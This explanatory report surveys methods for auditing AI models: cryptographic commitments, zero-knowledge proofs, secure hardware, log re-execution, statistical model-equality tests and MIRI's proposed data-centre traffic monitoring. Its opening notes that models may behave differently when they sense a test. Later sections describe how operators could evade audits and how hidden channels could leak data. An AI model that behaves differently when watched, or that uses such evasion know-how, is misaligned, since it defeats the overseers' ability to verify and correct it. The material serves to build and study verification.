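A model may behave differently in a test, so an auditor could look at real use instead. Maurice Chiodo, a University of Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues for this in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026). He says auditors can't rely on test environments alone and need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking".

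Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote its study, is not convinced that people should review random samples of real interactions. He objects that this "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

Random samples of real conversations and test queries written by an auditor serve different purposes. A random sample is the better guide to how a model usually behaves, and the auditor does not have to disguise a test as ordinary use. But it is poor at finding rare behaviour. If a model gives dangerous help in one conversation out of 100,000, an auditor who reads 10,000 random conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no example. If the danger would arise only in a situation that no user has yet created, no sample will contain it. The auditor then has to create the situation, and the model may respond to signs that it is being tested.

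An auditor can reduce that risk by starting from real conversations and changing only the detail that the test requires. With our lender, the auditor could take a past applicant's file and raise or lower her income. This requires records of real use, which usually come from the company, and the company could leave out conversations or applicants it doesn't want the auditor to see.

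## Cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A lender that controls its own archive can delete an awkward application months after deciding on it. If the lender gives the regulator a cryptographic commitment that fixes each day's records without revealing them, the regulator can detect any later change. The lender can commit to a model in the same way before an audit begins. These commitments don't show that the records are true or that the model is fair.

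### How a commitment works

Most commitments use a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters. Suppose the lender writes its decision on an applicant as 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The hash of "1" begins 6b86b273, and the hash of "0" begins 5feceb66. Nobody knows a practical way to run the function backwards, but the regulator can still work out the decision by hashing both digits and seeing which result matches.

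To prevent this, the lender adds a long random number, known as a salt:

1. The lender joins the decision to a secret random number and hashes the two together.
2. It sends the hash to the regulator, who records the date.
3. When the regulator asks, the lender reveals the decision and the random number.
4. The regulator hashes them and checks that the result matches the earlier hash.

The commitment is hiding because the regulator could learn the decision before the third step only by guessing the random number, which is impractical. It is binding because the lender could change the decision only by finding another random number that gives the same hash with the opposite decision, which is also impractical.

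The lender can commit to the whole archive with a single hash instead of sending one for every record. It hashes the records in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains. To open one record out of a million, it sends the record with about 20 of the intermediate hashes, and the regulator recomputes the path to the final value.

A commitment can reveal whether records were changed later, but not whether they were true to begin with. If a compliance officer changes a refusal to an approval before the lender commits to that day's records, the hashes will still match when an auditor checks them.

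### Commit first, sample afterwards

If the regulator names its 400 applicants before the lender commits to a model, the lender can build in exceptions for the ten refused group B applicants it must approve to pass the audit. The committed model then really does give passing answers.

If the lender has to commit to its model first, it must choose its exceptions without knowing which customers the regulator will audit. The regulator will draw 200 of the 5,000 customers in group B, so each exception has a 4% chance of being in the audit set, and on average fewer than one of the ten would be. To narrow the expected gap by five points, the lender would have to approve about 250 more people in group B, which would make the committed model fairer to its customers as a whole. R²esPIR also has the company commit first, but to its answers instead of its model.

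The lender may worry that the regulator will pick applicants who make the lender look bad, so the two can draw the sample together. Each picks a secret number from 0 to 9,999 and sends the other a commitment to it. Once both commitments have arrived, they reveal the numbers, add them and keep the last four digits. If the lender picked 4,812 and the regulator 7,305, the sum is 12,117 and the first applicant is number 2,117. Neither side can steer the result, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's. The side that reveals last could refuse to open its commitment if it disliked the outcome, so a refusal has to count against the side that refuses.

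Joshua Kroll and colleagues brought commitments into the legal debate about automated decisions with a law review article, *Accountable algorithms* (2017). A blog post on the work, also called *accountable algorithms* (2016), explains their central aim, procedural regularity, which means that an organisation announces a rule in advance and applies it consistently. The organisation can keep part of the rule secret if it commits to that part cryptographically. The talk *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes a protocol with logs that let the public verify that all decisions followed the same policy.

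A rule can be consistent and still unfair, for example if it refuses everyone in group B. But without consistency, the regulator could infer little about anyone else from its findings about 400 applicants.

### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

Once the lender has committed to a model, the regulator could demand the model itself and run it. Lenders resist this because the model is a trade secret, and the training data contain customers' personal details. A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender show that a statement about the committed model is true without revealing anything else about it. The statement might be one of these:

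- The committed model gives these 400 answers to these 400 applications (a proof of inference).
- The committed model is the result of a stated training procedure on a committed dataset (a proof of training).
- The committed model's gap on these 400 applications is at most 0.10 (a proof of fairness).

With a proof of fairness, the regulator doesn't see the individual answers. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) sets out three requirements for such proofs. An honest lender can always convince the regulator (completeness), a lender whose statement is false has only a negligible chance of doing so (soundness), and the regulator learns nothing except that the statement is true (zero knowledge).

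To produce a proof, the lender's software first turns the calculation into equations. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, show how this works for division with rounding. To prove that a divided by c rounds to b, the lender also supplies a remainder r, and the proof has to show that

2a + c = 2c·b + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c

For example, 17 divided by 5 rounds to 3, because 2 × 17 + 5 = 10 × 3 + 9. If the lender claimed the answer was 4, the remainder would be −1, which the condition rules out.

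A neural network can require billions of such equations, and checking them one by one would take the regulator longer than running the model. Many proof systems avoid this by turning the numbers into a polynomial and testing it at a random point. The simplest case is a check that two lists of hidden numbers are the same. Suppose the lender has committed to the numbers 3, 5 and 2, and later has to use the same numbers in a calculation. They define the polynomial

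g(z) = 3z + 5z² + 2z³

After the lender has committed, the regulator picks a random value of z, say 10. The original numbers give 30 + 500 + 2,000 = 2,530. If the lender had changed the last number to 4, the result would be 4,530. Two different polynomials of this degree can agree at no more than three points, so a random z drawn from a huge range will almost certainly expose any change. One test is enough even for a list of a million numbers. To keep the result from revealing anything about the hidden numbers, the lender adds a random number that it also committed to beforehand.

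The regulator can check the proof quickly, but Franzese and colleagues note that producing it often takes orders of magnitude more computing than the calculation itself.

### ZKAudit, from commitment to verdict

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZKAudit, a system for proving both how a company trained a neural network and what an audit of it found. It works as follows:

1. The company commits to every example in its training data and publishes the commitments.
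2. Public random numbers determine the order in which it uses the examples, so that it can't use the order to influence the model.
3. It trains the model and produces a proof for each step, showing that the new weights follow from the old ones and the data.
4. It publishes the proofs and a salted commitment to the final weights.
5. The auditor sends a function to compute, such as "Is the gap on these applications at most 0.10?"
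6. The company runs the function on the committed data and weights, then publishes the answer with a proof that it used them.
7. The auditor checks the proofs and compares the answer with the standard.

Anyone can repeat the last step later without the company's help, at about ten milliseconds per proof.

The researchers tested ZKAudit on MobileNet v2, an image model with about 3.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and on a film recommender with about one million. Proving one training step on one image took 48 seconds to five and a half minutes, depending on numerical precision. For one film rating, it took 3 to 24 seconds. At high precision, the image models were only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate than normally trained ones.

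They estimated the cost of several kinds of audit from the price of rented cloud computers:

| Audit | What the company has to compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Has the recommender pushed an item down? (to within 5 points) | The item's rank against 600 samples | $0.42 |
| The same question (to within 1 point) | The item's rank against 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| Do the training data contain a copyright holder's images? | A comparison with 1,020 training images | $108 |
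| How would the recommender behave if its inputs had been different? | Two complete training runs | $8,456 |

The sample sizes in the first two rows follow from a standard formula, n = ln(2/δ) / (2e²), where e is the margin of error and δ is the chance of exceeding it, here 0.1 for 90% confidence. Reducing the margin of error to a fifth takes 25 times as many samples, and the cost rises in proportion.

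The first three audits are cheap partly because their prices leave out the proof of training. The last row implies that proving one training run of the recommender cost roughly $4,200. The researchers trained the models in full but estimated the cost of the training proofs instead of producing them all. They also compare the $8,456 with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for its financial audit. The comparison favors ZKAudit because a financial audit covers a whole company, while the ZKAudit figure covers only a small film recommender.

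The copyright test and a test of demographic disparity, which cost the same, both used photographs of flowers. They measure the cost of the computation, not how well the audit would detect a real problem. ZKAudit also reveals the model's architecture, though not its weights.

### Certificates based on customers' decisions

A proof of fairness covers only the loan applications used to produce it. If the lender chooses them, it can pick a set on which its model looks fair. Even if the regulator chooses them, the lender can use a different model for its customers. Franzese and colleagues designed OATH to deal with both problems by involving the customers.

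Before serving customers, the lender commits to its model and proves that the gap is within the tolerance on a test dataset. When someone applies, her software signs the application and the lender signs its decision. The applicant's software then hashes the application and decision together and sends the hash to the regulator, who learns nothing about her from it. These steps took about a quarter of a second per applicant in the researchers' tests.

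At the audit, the lender commits to its records of all the applications and proves that the gap across them is within the tolerance. The regulator then draws ν records at random from each group. For each one, the lender has to prove that the committed model produced the decision and that the record matches the hash the applicant sent. If the lender has distorted the gap by ε, whether by altering its records or by using another model, the probability of catching it is at least

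1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

The division by two allows for a lender that splits its false records between the groups. Our lender has five excess points to hide, so ε is 0.05, and checking 119 records from each group gives at least a 95% chance of catching it. As with other random checks, the number of customers hardly affects that chance.

The researchers recommend checking 3,800 records from each of the two groups. A lender that distorts the gap by one percentage point then has about five chances in a billion of escaping detection. They give the same figure for 1,000 records per group, but by their formula the chance is about 0.7%. The audit of a simple linear model took about 83 minutes on a laptop. For an image network with 42.5 million parameters, they estimate an average of just under ten seconds per customer query. An earlier system, FairProof, took around four minutes per query for a network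 with 130 parameters, though it proves a different kind of fairness.

#### What OATH requires of customers

OATH assumes that customers are real, don't lie in their applications, and don't collude with the lender. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and the lender approves 600 in group A and 450 in group B. If the lender could invent 100 approved applicants in group B, it would report 550 approvals out of 1,100, or 50%, and the gap in approval rates would shrink from 15 percentage points to 10.

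Omitting customers can have the same effect. If 100 of the refused applicants in group B never send a hash and the lender leaves them out, the approval rate among the rest is also 50% (450 out of 900). The regulator therefore needs an independent count of applications, and someone other than the lender should write or inspect the software that sends the hashes.

*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), the conference version, calls the result an "online" certificate because it covers the data the model processes in use.

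### Arc: a receipt for each decision

A loan applicant may not learn that something was wrong with her rejection until a year later. By then, the lender may have replaced the model it used. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes Arc, a system that gives her a receipt tying the decision to the model and its training data.

Several banks, for example, may want to train a credit model together without showing one another their customers' data. They can do this with multi-party computation, in which each computer holds only a share of every number, and the share is meaningless on its own. An income of 45 might be split into the shares 812, 377 and −1,144, which add up to 45. The computers can add and multiply incomes by exchanging messages about their shares, and no computer sees an actual income.

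After training, Arc produces a receipt, signed by the parties, with commitments to each bank's data and the finished model. When the model decides on an application, Arc adds commitments to the application and the decision. The applicant's receipt is 720 bytes, however large the model is.

If she asks for an audit, the banks must re-enter their original data and model. Arc checks these against the receipt, using a random-point test like the one above, and identifies any party whose inputs don't match. It then computes the answer to her question without revealing the data. She might ask which details of her application mattered most, whose training data influenced the decision, or whether similar applicants would have received the same decision.

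Arc's checks add little time to training. For a model with 3,000 parameters, they added 5 seconds to 119 seconds of secure training. For an 85-million-parameter version of BERT, an older language model, they added 11 minutes to an estimated 5.4 days. Recomputing ordinary hashes inside the secure calculation would have added 1.1 days, and another earlier method would have added 16 weeks. Arc's checks on a single decision take at least ten times as long as the decision, but still only seconds or a few minutes.

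The underlying secure computation is the larger obstacle. The 5.4 days covered only one pass over 2,500 training examples, on computers that were connected by a fast local network and assumed to follow the protocol. The researchers did not try training BERT over a slower network with participants who might cheat, which they consider beyond the current state of the art.

Arc also requires at least one of the computers doing the secure calculation to be honest. A lender that trains and runs its model alone has no independent partner, so it would have to supply zero-knowledge proofs of training and inference, which take extra computation. Because Arc audits one decision at a time, a regulator that wants to measure a gap between groups would have to collect many receipts.

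### Proofs for large language models

Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters as the models in the ZKAudit and OATH tests. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on more efficient ways to verify a language model's answers, collects proving times for Llama 2, a family of models Meta released in 2023. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a proof system specialised for language models. The most recent figures come from *zkLLMPoT*, published in October 2026.

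| Source | Parameters | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DiFR* | 7 billion | One token, with a general-purpose system | 44 minutes |
| *DiFR* | 13 billion | One run of the model, with zkLLM | 13 minutes, plus 16 to commit to the weights |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 7 billion | One run of the model, with zkLLM | 6.5 minutes |
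| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | Selected operations in one run on 512 tokens | 2.2 minutes |

The tests differ in hardware and in what they cover, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress. Checking a proof is much faster than generating one. For the 7-billion-parameter model, checking zkLLM's proof took 2.4 seconds.

*DiFR* extrapolates the 13-billion-parameter figures to a 2,000-token answer and estimates 23 days for the commitments and 18 days for the proofs. These estimates are probably too high. The company has to commit to its weights only once, and a language model can process a finished answer in a single pass, so the company doesn't need a separate proof for every token.

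Proof time grows more slowly than model size. In the *zkLLMPoT* tests, proofs for a model with 104 times as many parameters took 8.3 times as long. The system is meant to prove training, but these figures are for a single run of a model, not a full training process. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is substantially harder than proving inference because training takes far more computation, each step depends on the one before, and many steps involve randomness.

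A company can also divide the work of producing a proof among many computers. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a language model separately, so with enough computers the wait is little longer than the slowest layer takes, though the total amount of computing does not fall. The verifier also checks that the committed weights belong to the model the company has announced.

These speeds are more useful for an occasional audit than for everyday service, because a regulator can wait much longer for a proof than a chatbot's users can. At 6.5 minutes each, proofs for 400 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 43 hours on one machine, which is acceptable for an audit. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) likewise recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, and proofs of a random sample for systems that answer a constant stream of queries.

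The largest model in the table has 13 billion parameters. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) still describes proofs as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions. A regulator therefore can't yet count on a full proof when auditing one of the most capable language models.

A verifier might accept weaker evidence. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a protocol in which the company commits to all the intermediate values of a run, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then opens a small selection of them. The verifier checks these in about 12 milliseconds. But the company has to reveal some of its weights, and the verifier sees only part of the calculation.

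### What a valid proof establishes

Suppose the lender commits to a model on 1 March, the regulator draws 400 applicants on 2 March, and the lender returns a valid proof of fairness on 3 March. Unless someone has broken the cryptography or the proof software is faulty, the regulator knows that the model fixed on 1 March has a gap of at most 0.10 on those 400 applications.

ZKAudit cannot verify that the training data are truthful. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no protection against data that someone manipulated before the company committed to them. They suggest combining it with proofs that the data came from a particular database and that the company prepared them correctly, but the database may still contain false entries.

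A proof of training may also cover only part of a model's history. ZKAudit lets a company start from a public model that someone else has already trained. A copyright holder could then learn that her photographs are not in the data the company added, but they might still be in the data used to train the public model.

A proof also can't show that the standard is the right one. If a regulator sets too generous a tolerance, or chooses a measure that misses the harm it is worried about, a lender can honestly prove compliance and customers will be no better off. Translating a legal rule into a function takes judgement, and people affected by the rule should be able to read the function even if they can't see the model.

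Finally, the proof applies only to a file, and the lender may be running a different model for its customers. To detect this, the regulator can collect hashes from customers, as in OATH, or rely on secure hardware or re-running logged computations.

### Certificates that hold beyond the test data

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a certificate computed on a fixed dataset does not guarantee how the model will behave on other data. The paper proposes a stricter definition of security, under which a certificate is secure only if its guarantee extends to new data from the same population. It also provides a general template for audit protocols and proves that the template meets this definition.

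The practical first step for our regulator is to draw fresh data after the lender has committed to a model. This also helps against soft manipulation, such as choosing the most convenient of fifty models.

The regulator also has to allow for chance in its own sample. With 200 applicants from each group, the true gap could easily be eight points wider than the measured one. To certify with 95% confidence that the true gap is at most ten points, the regulator would need to measure a gap of about two points or less. With 5,000 applicants from each group, the allowance falls to about 1.6 points, so a measured gap of up to about 8.4 points would be enough.

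The regulator needs a new sample of applications for every commitment, because the lender has seen the old ones and can tailor its next model to them. This can become expensive if the lender updates its model often.

Decisions on real customers provide a steady supply of new data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* notes that OATH, unlike earlier systems, can fall back on guarantees based on customers' queries when the original test data prove unreliable. Such guarantees can also reveal when an honest lender's unchanged model no longer meets the tolerance, for example because a recession has changed who applies for loans.

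## Checking that the audited model is the one in use

Even a flawless audit of a lender's model doesn't show how the lender makes decisions about its customers if it uses a different model for them. Meta, for example, entered one version of Llama 4 on LMArena and released another. To check that the audited model is the one in use, the regulator can require the lender to use secure hardware. It can also re-run a sample of the lender's recorded work, or compare the answers from the lender's service with those of a reference model.

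### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. It encrypts its memory, so the owner of the machine should be unable to see or alter what happens inside. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which code the environment has loaded. It signs with a secret key that is meant never to leave the chip, so a lender can't simply write its own attestation.

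Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose using this hardware for both the audit and the service:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the test data.
2. The protected environment starts up, creates an encryption key and issues an attestation. The company and the auditor check that it is running the software they expect.
3. The company sends its model and the auditor sends the tests, each encrypted so that only the environment can read them.
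4. The environment runs the tests. It then signs a statement linking the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and publishes it in a public log.
5. To serve users, the company loads its model into another protected environment. This compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ.
6. A user sends an encrypted question and gets back an answer with an attestation that ties it to the audited model and its test result.

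The auditor tests the model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the company. Our lender could send an attestation with every refusal letter, so that applicant 212 could check that the audited model had decided her case.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They had to use a 4-bit version, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering multiple-choice knowledge questions, summaries and toxic conversations. The table compares the prototype with the same 4-bit model on an ordinary processor and a 16-bit version on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs language models. A token is a word or part of a word.

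| | Protected environment | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By the prices in the paper's table, the prototype's protected environment costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper gives the figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor. Most of the difference comes from running without a GPU, and the researchers expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times on GPUs that support protected environments. When they wrote, such an environment could not span several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models. A typical credit model is much smaller and would run easily on the prototype's hardware.

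Schnabl and colleagues also suggest a shortcut for models that are too large for the environment. The environment would compress the model, certify that the small version came from the large one, and run the tests on the small version. The company could then serve the large one, so users would get a model that nobody had tested. In the prototype's results, the 4-bit version's accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower than the 16-bit version's, though other settings differed too.

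#### Trusting the manufacturer

An attestation is only as reliable as the company that makes the hardware, which in the prototype is Amazon. Amazon also runs the data centre. A regulator might accept this when auditing a lender, but would be unlikely to when auditing Amazon itself. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers. A false result would then have to go undetected on every manufacturer's hardware, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could leak the model or the tests.

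Memory encryption is supposed to protect against someone with physical access to the machine, but researchers have broken protected environments by observing patterns in the encrypted memory, sending malicious interrupts, and making two memory addresses refer to the same location. An attestation identifies the software version, so users can reject versions with known flaws, but not those with unpublished flaws. A company that keeps the servers in its own building has plenty of time to look for an unpublished flaw.

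The company also has to route its customers through the protected environment. If it serves some of them from a second, unprotected server, attestations from the protected one will still be valid. Users are protected only if they, or their software, reject answers without an attestation. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* points out that providers also have to adopt the hardware.

### Re-running recorded work

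A regulator can also check a service after the fact. The operator logs the input, output and settings of each run and commits to the log, so that it can't rewrite the entries later. The regulator then picks entries at random, runs the declared model on the same inputs and compares the results. A few hundred entries are enough to find a fault that affects 1% of the log.

This is easy to check for our lender. Given applicant 212's file, the declared model should produce the refusal in the log, and the log should match her letter. Language models are harder to check because the same model can give different answers to the same question even when no randomness is intended. According to *DiFR*, a large Qwen model set to always choose the most likely token gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs of one prompt.

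The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, so adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model does billions of such sums, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other users' requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

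#### Setting a tolerance

*DiFR* gets around this by not generating a new answer. The verifier feeds the operator's answer into its own copy of the model and works out, for each token, what it would have chosen after the same preceding text. The operator also has to reveal the seed, the number that determines the random choices. Each candidate token then has a fixed score:

score = model's score + temperature × random number from the seed

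The model picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the verifier's copy gives "approve" 3.30, "accept" 3.29 and "refuse" 1.90. If the operator's answer has "accept", the gap from the highest total is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it has "refuse", the gap is 1.40, which is far more suspicious. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens. More than 98% of tokens normally match exactly, so an honest operator's average is very small.

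To set the tolerance, the verifier runs the correct model on several types of trusted hardware and records how large the average gap gets. It raises an alarm only if the operator's average gap is clearly larger than that. With three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, the researchers could reliably detect a 4-bit version from about 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler saving, in which the operator compresses only the model's working memory to 8 bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. At a few dollars per million tokens, even the larger check costs a cent or two.

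A tolerance that covers more kinds of honest hardware also gives a dishonest operator more room to deviate undetected. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the standard test could detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the operator, but not when the researchers pooled results from different GPUs. One widely used program for running models caused deviations about as large as compressing the working memory did, and the researchers left it out of their main set of honest setups. Whoever sets the tolerance therefore has to decide which differences users should have to accept, and statistics alone can't settle that.

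Some operators could avoid the need for a tolerance. *EigenAI* (2026) is a company's description of its own system, which fixes the order of the calculations so that a repeat run must match to the last bit. Exact matching makes disputes easy to resolve, but it is harder to require of services that use different chips and software.

The check needs the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on models whose weights are public. For a lender's private model, the regulator needs a copy or a secure place to run one. An outsider doesn't need a seed if they ask the service to always choose the most likely token, but a dishonest provider could use the right model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

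*DiFR* also tests a method that doesn't need the seed. The operator saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal signals, and two tokens are enough to reveal a 4-bit version of the model. But an operator could write any answer it liked, run the correct model over the text and save a perfect fingerprint. That wouldn't help a provider trying to save computing power, because it would still have to run the correct model, but a lender that only wanted to change ten decisions could do it with very little extra computing.

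### Recording traffic outside the operator's control

Re-running the decisions in a log shows whether the entries are correct, but it won't reveal any decisions that the lender left out, such as those made by a model other than the audited one. A regulator therefore needs a record that the lender can't edit.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes one way to check that the audited model is the one in use. The working paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, considers a hypothetical treaty between rival states such as the United States and China. It assumes that neither side would trust the other's chips or any single supplier's secure hardware.

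Devices on the network cables would copy all traffic entering or leaving a group of AI servers, hash it, and send the verifier only the hashes. The operator would keep the original data and recompute the hashes to check that the devices leaked nothing else. Later, the verifier would choose some hashes at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre.

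These computers would come from at least three suppliers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each computer would reconstruct the recorded work, re-run it and check it against the agreed rules. They would release a result only if their findings matched, and it would usually reveal little more than that the sample had passed. Each party could use fast commercial chips for the heavy computation without trusting them. A simple, trusted device would give such a chip the inputs but not the operator's claimed output, so the chip couldn't copy it.

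An operator that could not produce data matching a hash would fail the check immediately. Failing to reproduce an output would be more ambiguous, because the cause could be cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. Cankaya says the two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate. Otherwise, a cheating operator could dismiss every alarm as a malfunction, or the agreement could collapse over false alarms.

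#### Existing parts and missing ones

Nobody has built the whole system, but many of its parts exist. Stock exchanges, armed forces and telephone companies already copy network traffic for monitoring, and the Frankfurt exchange's operator used 60 devices to do this. Optical splitters, which duplicate the light in a fibre, are simple enough to inspect under a microscope. Arms inspectors have developed sealed systems that analyse secret measurements of nuclear warheads and give only a yes or no. Cankaya has written software that exactly reproduces the rounding in a 4-billion-parameter model's calculations, though he calls it a proof of concept and has not optimised it for speed.

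The version of the recording device that two hostile states could both trust still needs engineering tests and deliberate attempts to break it. Cankaya's open questions also include how to install and power the equipment securely and what traffic an AI data centre produces in practice. His target is for the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

The design also depends on physical security. Inspectors would have to monitor the perimeter, the cables, who enters the building and which machines they touch, and any unusual radio signals or sounds. Cankaya thinks inspectors could realistically keep hidden communication below a few kilobits per second, but not eliminate it. At one kilobit per second, copying out the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits each would take about four years, but sending a 500-word answer would take less than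 half a minute. The limit would protect against large transfers but do little to stop someone from asking a hidden model questions.

Most of this would be excessive for a lender, whose customers already hold an outside record in the form of their letters.

### Comparing a service with a reference model

When the operator provides neither attestations nor logs, an outsider can ask the service questions and compare its answers with those of a trusted copy of the audited model. A language model's wording can vary each time it answers the same question, so the comparison has to be statistical.

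Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a widely used method. The auditor sends the service 20 to 25 prompts, about ten times each, and does the same with the reference model. It then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character. If the two models are identical, an answer from the service should resemble one from the reference as closely as two answers from the same source resemble each other. The test statistic is

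agreement within the service + agreement within the reference − 2 × agreement between them

where each term is an average. Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 12 positions on average. If answers from different sources also agree at 12, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they agree at only 9, it is 6. To find out whether chance could explain a 6, the auditor can mix all the answers together, split them at random into two piles and recalculate, many times over. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

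The researchers tested this on models they had compressed or watermarked (altered so that the text carries a hidden signal). The median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. They then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered versions of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, had co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

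The eleven services that deviated were not necessarily cheating, because compression, a watermark or a wrong setting can all change a model's answers. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any such changes. Some deviations were large, though. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model, did.

An auditor who has no copy of the model can compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. For example, a regulator auditing a chatbot could save a set of answers during the audit and ask the same questions through an ordinary account a month later.

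#### Later studies of the method's power

Gao and colleagues had found the test strong against 8-bit versions, but later results have been less encouraging. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* applied the test to smaller models that a provider had compressed to 8 bits. The test detected them less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false alarm rate.

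The test also repeats each prompt about ten times, which could reveal the audit to a dishonest provider. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore sends the service each prompt only once and ranks the answer among about 100 answers from the reference model. If the service is running the reference model, every rank should be equally likely.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tested adapted versions of both methods on a provider that uses a substitute model for 10% of requests. With 200 requests, neither method ever detected the substitution. The researchers had widened the tests' tolerances to avoid accusing honest providers, which use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions.

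The company's own method scores how unlikely each answer is under the reference model. It adjusts for anything that makes the whole batch more or less likely, such as a different temperature, and then counts the answers that still stand out. On 26 services the researchers considered honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the method detected the substitute at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit took a few minutes of GPU time and cost less than $0.16 in fees.

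The method had one notable failure, when the researchers substituted an older Qwen model for a newer one of the same size. With a provider's usual settings, the method detected the older model 69% of the time when its answers came from an outside provider, but never when they came from the developer's own platform. Doubling the number of requests did not help. The comparison with the other tests comes from a company promoting its own method, so independent researchers should repeat it.

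A pass is therefore weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test of Gao and colleagues on unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and found clear differences from the official versions. The paper warns against treating a pass as a certificate of honest service, because the test covers only the answers the auditor collected.

### Undeclared systems and changes around the model

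All of these checks work only for systems that the auditor knows about. An attestation covers the environment that issued it, a log covers the work that someone recorded, and a statistical test covers a service that the auditor can query. If the lender uses a second model for applications that arrive through brokers and never mentions it, these checks will not reveal that model. Even network recording works only in data centres where the verifier has installed the equipment.

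Cankaya suggests looking for unexplained capacity at known sites. A verifier could compare the servers' computing power with what the recorded work would need. The verifier could also fill the servers' memory with random data and ask for pieces of it at short notice, to check that no space is left for a hidden model. Researchers have only begun to test this on AI hardware, and it would reveal nothing about sites the operator had concealed.

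A company can also change how a system behaves without altering the model. Our lender's model might give every applicant the same score as on the day of the audit, while a new rule sends group B applicants with borderline scores to a manual review that usually ends in refusal. The model's hash would still match, and re-running the model would give the same scores as in the audit. A chatbot's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, the filters that screen its answers, and tools such as web search or access to a user's files.

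Statistical tests may be designed to ignore such changes. *API-TAIL* treats default instructions as legitimate variation because honest providers often add them. That makes sense for a customer checking that she is getting the model she paid for, but not for a regulator concerned with what the chatbot tells people.

Attestations and logs can cover these parts if the auditor includes them from the start. The protected environment can load the filters and standing instructions along with the model. The log can record the full input, including any instructions the company added, and the final answer the user received. In the lender's case, the auditor would check the letter applicant 212 received as well as the score the model gave her.

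## Self-reported compliance and its limits

Between audits, a regulator depends largely on what a lender tells it. The public depends even more on companies' reports, because outsiders can't query an unreleased model or read a company's logs. Several recent laws require AI companies to report on themselves, but few require anyone independent to check the reports.

### What outsiders can check

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, publish four main kinds of report. In a safety framework, the company states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card describes a new model's abilities, test results and safeguards. A risk report assesses the danger from the company's models more broadly, including those it uses only internally. An incident notice describes something that went wrong.

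| Report | An outsider can check | An outsider usually cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | What it promises and when the company changed it | Whether staff follow it |
| System card | Scores on public tests, if the tested version is available | Scores on private tests or unreleased versions |
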